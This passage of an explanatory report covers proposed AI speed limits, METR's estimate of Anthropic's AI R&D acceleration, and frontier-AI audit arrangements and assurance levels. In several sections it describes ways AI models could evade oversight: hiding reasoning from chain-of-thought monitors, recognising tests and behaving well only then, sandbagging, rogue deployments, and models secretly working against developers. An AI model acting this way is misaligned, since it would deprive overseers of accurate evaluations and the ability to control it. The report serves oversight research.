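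*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the waiting time looking for better training methods and then improve very quickly once the limit rose. That would be less worrying if the milestone for raising the limit really required better monitoring, because the delay would have served its purpose.

Kaplan also concedes, in support of Pachocki's case, that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor can read it. Claude Mythos 5.1 can also control what appears in its written reasoning better than earlier models when asked to. A limit on pretraining could therefore give researchers time to replace chain-of-thought monitors, even if it left other routes to greater capability open. Kaplan is more hopeful that developers can keep up by strengthening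 their separate monitoring models as the main models grow.

### Kaplan's alternatives

Kaplan supports sharing loss data but would combine several measures instead of using loss as the only limit. He suggests a capability score measured after post-training, such as Epoch's index, and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. He would also track how much AI is speeding up AI research and have auditors inside the companies check the results.

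A capability score would have correctly ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. But developers can only measure it after they have built and post-trained the model, and a company could keep the score low by not bringing out everything the model can do. Loss can be measured earlier and doesn't depend on how fully the company brings out the model's abilities, so a limit based on both measures would be harder to evade. Pachocki's proposal allows this, since he asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

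Kaplan also favours a delay before companies use a new frontier model to develop its successor. According to Faisal, Amodei has proposed a version that would last a set number of days after training. This would require access to records of how a company uses its unreleased models, but not agreement on a safe level of loss.

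## Measuring how fast research moves inside a company

Tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, as Kaplan suggests, calls for measurements inside the companies, because developers use their best models for research months before outsiders can test them. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says companies can use thousands of times more computing power to run their models than ordinary users can. Even a public model may therefore achieve more inside the company that built it.

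The delay between finishing a model and releasing it matters more if AI is helping to build its successors. Suppose a company doubled its pace five months ago and releases each model four months after finishing it. Outsiders have seen one month of the faster progress, while the company has had five and has used the results in its next round of research.

AI R&D acceleration is the factor by which using AI speeds up AI development. If a company makes progress in 12 months that would have taken it 18 months without AI, the factor is 1.5. No frontier company works without AI, so researchers can't observe the 18 months and have to estimate them from the company's past, its staff's impressions or how much of the work AI now does.

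### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on November 5. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, and the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, as well as headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic turned down a small number of requests and removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

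METR concluded that Anthropic's pace was roughly twice its level between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. Most METR staff on the project agreed with this conclusion, but some disagreement remained. They had not expected the result, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress had depended on growing compute.

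The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index (AECI). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's plainer version, quoted by Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, is that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

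Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and which finished training between July and October.

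### Why METR credits AI rather than computing power

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute every year, but steady growth in compute produces only a steady pace of progress. As a rough calculation, suppose again that compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 6-fold, so effective compute grows 24-fold. To double the pace, effective compute would have to grow 24 × 24 = 576-fold a year. If efficiency still grew 6-fold, compute would have to grow 96-fold. Anthropic's spending has grown nowhere near that fast, and METR could check the training figures directly.

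Other causes are harder to exclude. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and covers AI risk, reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, a company whose pace has doubled would be at about 1.2 times its original pace without AI, so the AI R&D acceleration is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.

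The public evidence for the 80% is fairly thin. Researchers told METR that Claude had sped up their own areas a great deal, and one described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." The acceleration also began around when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, with AI's contribution growing later. If so, either AI's contribution grew just as the other causes faded, keeping the pace roughly constant since October 2025, or the pace is still rising. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have increased again recently.

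METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of compute, data or better algorithms, and found no significant ones. Its researchers are not confident in this conclusion, because their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they received more detailed information.

### How far the estimate could be wrong

Toby Ord attributes part of the rise in the index scores to a one-off jump from the unusually large training run behind Claude Mythos. 80,000 Hours reports that, after allowing for this jump, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 is half a year of progress at the old rate, which is a lot to attribute to one model, though not absurd given how far Mythos exceeded its predecessors. Ord's explanation is compatible with METR's finding on compute, since a single run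 can be unusually large while total compute grows steadily. But the earlier period also had large runs, and a fair comparison would remove the jumps from those too.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic let it publish, and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The public data therefore support an acceleration by a factor of between 1.4 and 2, and the case for the upper end depends on trusting METR. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version gave a figure near 2.

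Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own earlier models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did. If Anthropic was catching up, the doubling describes only that company and overstates how much the frontier has sped up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced that it was right.

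METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's bias towards tasks that are easy to check, or to reasons why Anthropic's growth was unusually slow from 2023 to 2025. An unusually slow baseline would inflate the ratio even if METR measured current progress correctly. If the normal pace was really 20% higher than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to 1.6.

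The errors could also be in the opposite direction. Automating more research tasks may speed progress up again, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the world. METR gives the example of mathematics, where benchmark scores have not begun to rise much faster, yet AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

### Anthropic's own threshold

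METR's estimate is close to a threshold that Anthropic set in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. The threshold is the point at which AI lets Anthropic make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

Anthropic has had to clarify the definition, which it previously worded as to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In an April 2026 note, which the website AI for Less Suffering reproduces, Anthropic conceded that readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. It said it meant doubling the rate of progress, which is much harder because productive researchers still have to wait for their experiments to run.

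In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from the company's private numbers, which is below the threshold of 2 by far less than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR also reviewed the private version of the risk report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

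Whether 1.97 meets the threshold depends on the baseline and on whether all of the acceleration counts or only the part that comes from AI. If only AI's part counts, METR's central estimates imply a factor of about 1.7, which is below the threshold. METR compared Anthropic with its own pace after March 2024, when Epoch's index was already rising almost twice as fast as in the preceding years. Against the 2018 to 2024 baseline in the older wording, Anthropic's pace would probably be well over double.

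Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and the policy together and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has since agreed in the latest filing for its share sale, judging both by its current pace and by what it expects from its next models. In the filing, Anthropic says only that it is evaluating the implications. A threshold is a weak trigger for burdensome precautions if a company can put itself on either side of it by choosing a baseline, even if the company applies it in good faith.

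### Why staff surveys are weak evidence

Employees' estimates of how much AI helps them have risen much faster than any measure of progress. The first row of the table comes from a comment quoted in *wunan's shortform* on LessWrong, the second from The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, and the other two from The Indian Express.

| Period | Claude model | Who answered | Self-reported productivity |
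|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Heavy users at Anthropic | Median 2×, mean over 3× |
| March 2026 | Mythos Preview | 130 employees | Median 4× |
| A few months before October 2026 | Mythos 5 | Employees | About 6× |
| October 2026 | Best internal model | Employees, in interviews and informal Slack polls | About 12× |

Part of the rise may be real, but the rows aren't a consistent series because Anthropic asked different people in different ways. METR called the Slack answers very weak evidence, since staff put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't translate directly into the same gain for the company. In May 2026, METR had made similar complaints about a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. It said the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing may have influenced people. METR thought the survey provided little evidence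 about the level of risk.

People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed that AI had made them faster. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) shows how widely the press covered the result, and people still cite the finding as evidence that AI slows programmers down.

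That reading is out of date, because METR reported in February 2026 that its follow-up trial showed some evidence of a speed-up and that developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier. METR could not estimate how much more, partly because it had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part. Some developers also now ran several AI agents at once, which made the time they spent on any one task hard to define. A trial like this also needs people who will do some of their tasks without AI, and those who benefit most from AI are the least willing to do so. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents the data as a sign that newer models bring material gains.

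The finding from the 2025 trial that is still relevant is the gap between how fast people think they work and how fast they actually work. That gap is a reason to discount a claim of 12-fold productivity, but it doesn't show by how much. The trial used much weaker models, and a developer who hands a whole task to an agent may judge the time saved better than one who shares the work with a chatbot.

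### From faster staff to faster progress

Even an accurate survey would overstate the effect on a company, because AI doesn't speed up every part of the work equally. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 60 of them 12 times faster. Those 60 hours shrink to five, the other 40 stay as they were, and the project takes 45 hours. The overall speed-up is 100 ÷ 45, or about 2.2. In general, if AI makes a fraction f of the work g times faster:

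overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / g)

If AI did the 60 hours of work instantly, the overall speed-up would still be only 2.5-fold. Extending the 12-fold gain to 90% of the work would make the overall speed-up 5.7-fold. Once AI is very good at some tasks, further speed-up depends mostly on the tasks it can't yet do.

This formula assumes that people go on doing the same mix of work. In practice they do more of whatever has become cheap, as the researcher with ten ideas for Claude did. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues reject, allows for this in an analysis of Anthropic's code output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. One standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, multiplies the inputs after raising each to a power:

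research output = coding^a × other work^(1 − a)

If coding and everything else matter equally, a is one half, and eight times as much code raises output by a factor of √8, or 2.83. Every version Kwa tried gave more than 2. For a 12-fold gain with a = 0.6, the same formula gives 4.4 instead of 2.2, so the estimate depends a lot on how freely researchers can rearrange their work.

Kwa's result holds only if today's code is as good and as concise as the old code. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain, and that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic counted only merged code, which partly answers this objection, but merged code can still be wordy or unnecessary.

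Faster researchers also share a limited supply of chips for experiments, so progress speeds up less than their labour does. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if AI assistance were worth as much as having all technical staff work four times as many hours, progress would speed up by only about 1.75 times. The author thought a fourfold gain very unlikely and guessed that the speed-up in labour was 1.55 times.

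That conversion lets us compare METR's finding with the surveys. If progress rises with roughly the 0.4 power of labour speed, making labour four times as fast makes progress 1.75 times as fast. For progress to be 1.7 times as fast, as METR's estimates imply, AI would have to make Anthropic's staff nearly four times as fast. That speedup is a third of what the staff reported in October, but more than twice what Redwood Research had guessed for Mythos. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, said after METR's report that he had been seriously wrong.

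### The automation index and Google's contrary result

An automation index measures how much of the research AI does, which avoids the problem of self-assessment. Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research work in September, under human supervision, according to the company's measures. 80,000 Hours notes that the share was almost zero earlier in the year. Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Many other curves could fit a short series that starts near zero, and the tasks that AI takes over first are probably the easiest.

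The index doesn't translate directly into speed. If the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also assists with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise what Claude leads. Anthropic's September measures also include shares of computing power, which are harder to fake than opinions but measure what goes into the research. A larger share for AI agents would mean the company relies on them more, whether or not they discover anything.

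Google DeepMind looked at its own progress in October 2026 and found no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

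Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, later seemed to disagree. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been thinking of newer models, or promoting them, and he gave no figure to compare with the October data.

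Both statements could also be true. A steady index shows that the lab is moving as fast as it used to, but doesn't show how fast it would be moving without AI. If better methods are getting harder to find, a lab without AI might have slowed from 14 points a year to 10. If AI kept the lab's pace at 14, its AI R&D acceleration would be 1.4, even though its chart would show a straight line.

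## What a third-party audit is and what it can establish

Google's finding that its progress had not sped up came from Google alone. METR's finding about Anthropic carries more weight, because METR is a separate organisation and saw the company's private data. But Anthropic decided how much of that data METR could publish. The value of an outside audit depends on what the auditor is allowed to see and publish, as well as on the auditor's skill.

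### Kinds of outside check

People in the industry use "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), describes an audit as a combination of evaluation and verification. Evaluation measures some property of a model or a company, and verification checks whether a particular claim, such as a figure for training compute, is true.

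AI companies can evaluate their own models without involving outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes how its members do this in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. They may compare a new model with one they already consider safe, or have novices simulate part of a biological attack with and without the model's help. Each company decides in its own safety framework which results would be intolerable.

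The table shows the usual arrangements, though individual contracts differ.

| Check | Who sets the criteria | Evidence | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own evaluation | The company | Whatever the company has | The company | The company |
| External testing | The tester, on topics agreed with the company | The model, sometimes without safeguards | Often the company, in cash or free model use | Often the company |
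| Review of a company's report | The company, through the claims it makes | The full report and supporting material | The company or the reviewer's donors | The reviewer, after the company's redactions |
| Audit | A law, a standard or the company's own commitments | Systems, records and staff | Usually the company | The auditor, within agreed confidentiality limits |
| Certification | A regulator or standards body | Proof that the company meets each requirement | Usually the company | The certifier, which grants or withdraws a certificate |
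| Government inspection | The law or a public agency | Whatever the law lets inspectors demand | Taxpayers | The agency |

OpenAI's older contracts gave it tight control over external testing. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes extracts that required testers to get written approval before publishing and treated anything they produced using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI said it used its approval to protect secrets and correct errors, and that it never made payment depend on the results. But a reader who sees only approved publications can't know what any unapproved ones would have contained.

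Reviewing a company's work makes sense when outsiders can't repeat it. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible. Few outsiders have the equipment for such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside groups to criticise its methods instead. It changed the final experiment in response and gave reasons for the suggestions it rejected.

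### What each level of access can show

An outsider with access only to the public interface can prove that a model is able to do something, since one clear success is enough. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model is unable to do it, because the model may have refused due to its safeguards, or the tester may not have found the right instructions or tools. The outsider also can't learn anything directly about unreleased models from public access.

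Testers can learn more from a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to answer any request, however harmful. OpenAI let testers in cybersecurity and biosecurity try GPT-5 with and without its safeguards. Testing the unprotected version helps show whether the public's safety depends on those safeguards. If that version can't help with an attack, a criminal who gets past the safeguards gains little.

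An outsider with access to a company's internal models can measure how capable the best of them are. Testers who can also read a model's raw chain of thought, or examine its internal activity, are more likely to notice if it is deliberately underperforming. Auditors can use documents and staff interviews to learn things that no model test can show, such as whether managers followed their own release rules. METR's staff have also tested the systems that monitor AI agents inside companies. METR's *Updates* list three-week exercises at Anthropic and, with Redwood Research, at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities that a customer could not have looked for.

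Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company by one part of it. An auditor's finding that a public chatbot is well protected might be correct even though a less restricted internal version does dangerous work. The company might also change the chatbot's tools or filters a week after the audit. The researchers therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse when those conditions change.

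Even with unlimited access to a model, an evaluator can't rule out rare failures by testing. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. A company that runs ten million such tasks a month could still have up to 10,000 failures. This calculation also assumes the tests resemble real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make results informative outside the setting of the test.

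Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes this worse. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tempting situations, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Evaluators will see it misbehave in only 2% of tests. They could correct the figure if they knew how often the model recognised a test, but the model may not mention in its written reasoning that it has recognised one. A model may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

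Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors make tests more realistic and examine a model's internals for sandbagging. Records of how models behave in ordinary work inside the company would also help, because nobody staged those situations. However, these records would omit any misbehaviour that the company's monitoring failed to capture.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can trust a finding. The level describes the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. The cost figures are the researchers' own estimates and are very uncertain.

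| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor must still assume | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, and some documents | The company's statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Some model internals, samples of training logs, computing records and staff | The samples are typical and nobody is deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
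| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and major decisions | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware and facilities at short notice | Nobody has found an unknown way around the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Such an audit can expose obvious dangers and glaring gaps between a company's policy and its documents, but not deliberate concealment. Because it covers only one system, it provides little evidence about the rest of the company.

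AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on direct evidence. They repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, interview staff in several departments, and check that the model they tested is the one customers are using. This can reveal that a company was careless or reported only its most flattering results, but it could still miss a hidden training run.

AAL-3 auditors follow training runs and safety decisions as they happen and may investigate anything. With good enough records of computing power, they could state that the company has conducted no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. Someone who expects the company to cheat whenever it can would still have doubts.

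Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for situations where neither side would accept the other's word, such as an agreement between the United States and China. Several audit teams with no ties to one another would inspect facilities without warning, and some would take chips apart to look for tampering.

In January 2026 the researchers judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced ones. An agreement to slow AI development would need more assurance than either level provides, because neither can rule out a secret training run.

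### METR's pilot with four developers

METR tried to assess several companies at once between February 16 and March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI, and access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

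METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The researchers did not think the agents could make it very hard to shut down, but expected that to change within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections. But each company could remove or anonymise its own private information, and METR disclosed these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR said nothing important to the conclusions was missing apart from the cases noted in the text.

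The most serious weakness was that any company could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. If a fifth company had joined and withdrawn after a bad result, readers would not know, and the remaining four might make the industry look safer than it was.

METR acknowledged that depending on the companies' goodwill affected what it reported. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says future assessments need clearer rules on what companies must disclose.

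### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also checked arguments that Anthropic wrote about its own models. For the first of these reviews, METR (2025) received the full and redacted drafts of Anthropic's report and asked for further evidence. Both organisations revised their documents several times. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

METR showed in a May 2026 review that it was willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. Anthropic had argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. It objected that the staff survey was weak, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating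 it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do research independently in key fields, and there were no public reports of it doing so. A company can therefore be right about a risk even when a reviewer finds its argument inadequate. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers could see how it had judged the report before Anthropic agreed to make changes.

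This kind of review starts with the evidence a company chooses to present. Anthropic's argument relied heavily on private tests and monitoring, some of which METR had seen in other projects. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. An auditor with a wider remit would have asked what else the company knew.

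### The autumn assessment and its redactions

METR chose broader questions for its autumn assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and saw far more evidence. The work resembled an AAL-2 audit in duration and access, but it examined the pace of progress, not the company's safety practices as a whole. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics.

METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information supporting them. METR could say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report.

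METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thought ideal.

Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that Chan and Huamani reproduce, he said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The concern is reasonable, because publishing a better research method could speed up every competitor, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. Only someone who has read the redacted passages can judge whether it justifies every redaction.

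A second trusted reader could check METR's judgement without making the secrets public. Brundage and colleagues propose that, at AAL-3, an oversight body should get the unredacted report and be able to inspect the audit itself. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see the full report.

### Evaluators inside the companies

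Anthropic has since begun the embedded evaluations that Amodei promised in September, which are separate from the autumn assessment. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six researchers have office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

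Anthropic can't block what METR publishes and may request redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. These terms are better than those in the autumn, but a finding about why progress has sped up might still involve architecture, in which case Anthropic could ask to redact those details.

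METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed its first agreements on November 16, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms, OpenAI provides what it thinks each evaluation needs, which can include unreleased models, source code and training data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

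Apollo's six-person team will spend four months checking four claims about whether OpenAI's models would secretly work against their developers. One claim is that the models have not attempted this during internal use, and another is that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Fixed claims make the work more like an audit because readers can see which ones Apollo confirmed.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

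Embedded evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear would make staff interviews less informative. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers.

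### Testing by the UK and US governments

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that they found safety problems, which developers then fixed. Some developers also let government testers see chains of thought and internal documents. Participation was voluntary, so this was external testing by public bodies rather than inspection.

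In February 2025 the US institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, arranged for Scale AI, a private company, to do some of the testing. Scale's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* explains that the institute and Scale would design tests together and Scale would run them. This would spare the government the cost of building its own testing facilities. Developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute, so the arrangement is poorly suited to finding problems that a developer wants to hide.

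Government testers don't depend on AI companies for income, and they can handle secret information about weapons. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to hold all the oversight power. They would leave most audits to private organisations and have governments set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors.

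Companies have good reason to worry about leaks, and better security could persuade them to share more with either kind of tester. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The UK institute and Anthropic have tried a secure computing environment designed to protect the company's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the company. So far they have used it only on small systems that no customer relies on.

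### Auditor independence and scarce expertise

KSL reports that METR is funded by donations rather than company money, but accepts free access to AI companies' models, including tokens, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company that withdrew this access could disrupt all of that work. This gives sceptics a reason to want a second opinion, though it doesn't show that METR softens its findings, and the May review is evidence that METR will criticise a company that gives it access.

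Accenture has more obvious conflicts of interest. Anthropic will pay it directly for embedded evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Tom's Guide describes $1 billion as the minimum that each of the two companies expects to invest in AI safety over five years, so critics who cited that figure as Accenture's fee appear to have been mistaken.

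Financial auditors who depended on a few large clients failed to prevent the frauds at Enron and Wirecard. Under some rules, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees now counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. An auditor whose clients all paid equal fees would need at least seven to stay under 15%, and only six companies signed the White House's September accord on outside evaluation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors who also work in other industries.

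They would prefer that auditors not depend financially on the company at all, and called for progress toward this by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the company to pay for the audit. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, but this works only for evaluators with generous donors, such as METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

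Money won't quickly produce enough qualified auditors. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants their number to grow as models become more capable.

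Many of the available experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but let other specialists take part if they disclose their holdings. A lead auditor could hire specialists from several organisations and take responsibility for the whole result. An accreditation programme would help companies and regulators find people with the right skills.

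### Audits without agreed criteria

A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against established accounting rules. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no accepted criteria detailed enough for this kind of check. METR could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but it had no common standard for how much risk was acceptable.

One early standard, AEF-1, covers the relationship between evaluator and company. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, keeps their payment independent of the results, and protects their freedom to choose methods. A company could meet these requirements even if no one had agreed how safe its models must be.

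Brundage and colleagues would draw the missing criteria from laws, international standards and companies' own commitments, with experts filling the gaps. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that the United States created after Enron. It would write standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. The government would give final approval to its standards.

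Precise criteria are easier to check than vague ones, but a company can meet them without achieving their purpose. If a rule says a company must monitor its AI agents "adequately", the auditor and the company will have to argue about what that means. A rule that staff must review every alert within a day is easy to check, but a company could comply by making its monitoring produce fewer alerts. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to choose their own tests and to widen an investigation when they find something unexpected.

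## How an auditor could tell a real slowdown from other explanations

Suppose a company announces that its best model has gained one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index in six months, when the recent trend would have brought seven. It says it has slowed down on purpose and invites an auditor to check. Six explanations fit the announcement:

- The company chose to do less work on capability.
- It ran short of money, chips or electricity.
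- It worked as hard as ever, but each step brought less improvement.
- It has better models and is keeping them to itself.
- Its models improved, but the tests are too easy to register the gain.
- The model, or the company, did worse on the tests than it could have.

Under three of the explanations (pacing, shortage and diminishing returns), the company's progress has really slowed, whatever its motives. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that a shortage could arise if chip factories and power grids don't expand fast enough, and diminishing returns could set in if more compute and data never produce the judgement of a great researcher. Anthropic thinks both are unlikely to stall progress. Under the other three explanations, progress has continued but the public score doesn't show it.

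### What each explanation would leave in the records

An auditor with good access could compare six kinds of record. The table shows what each explanation would normally leave in them.

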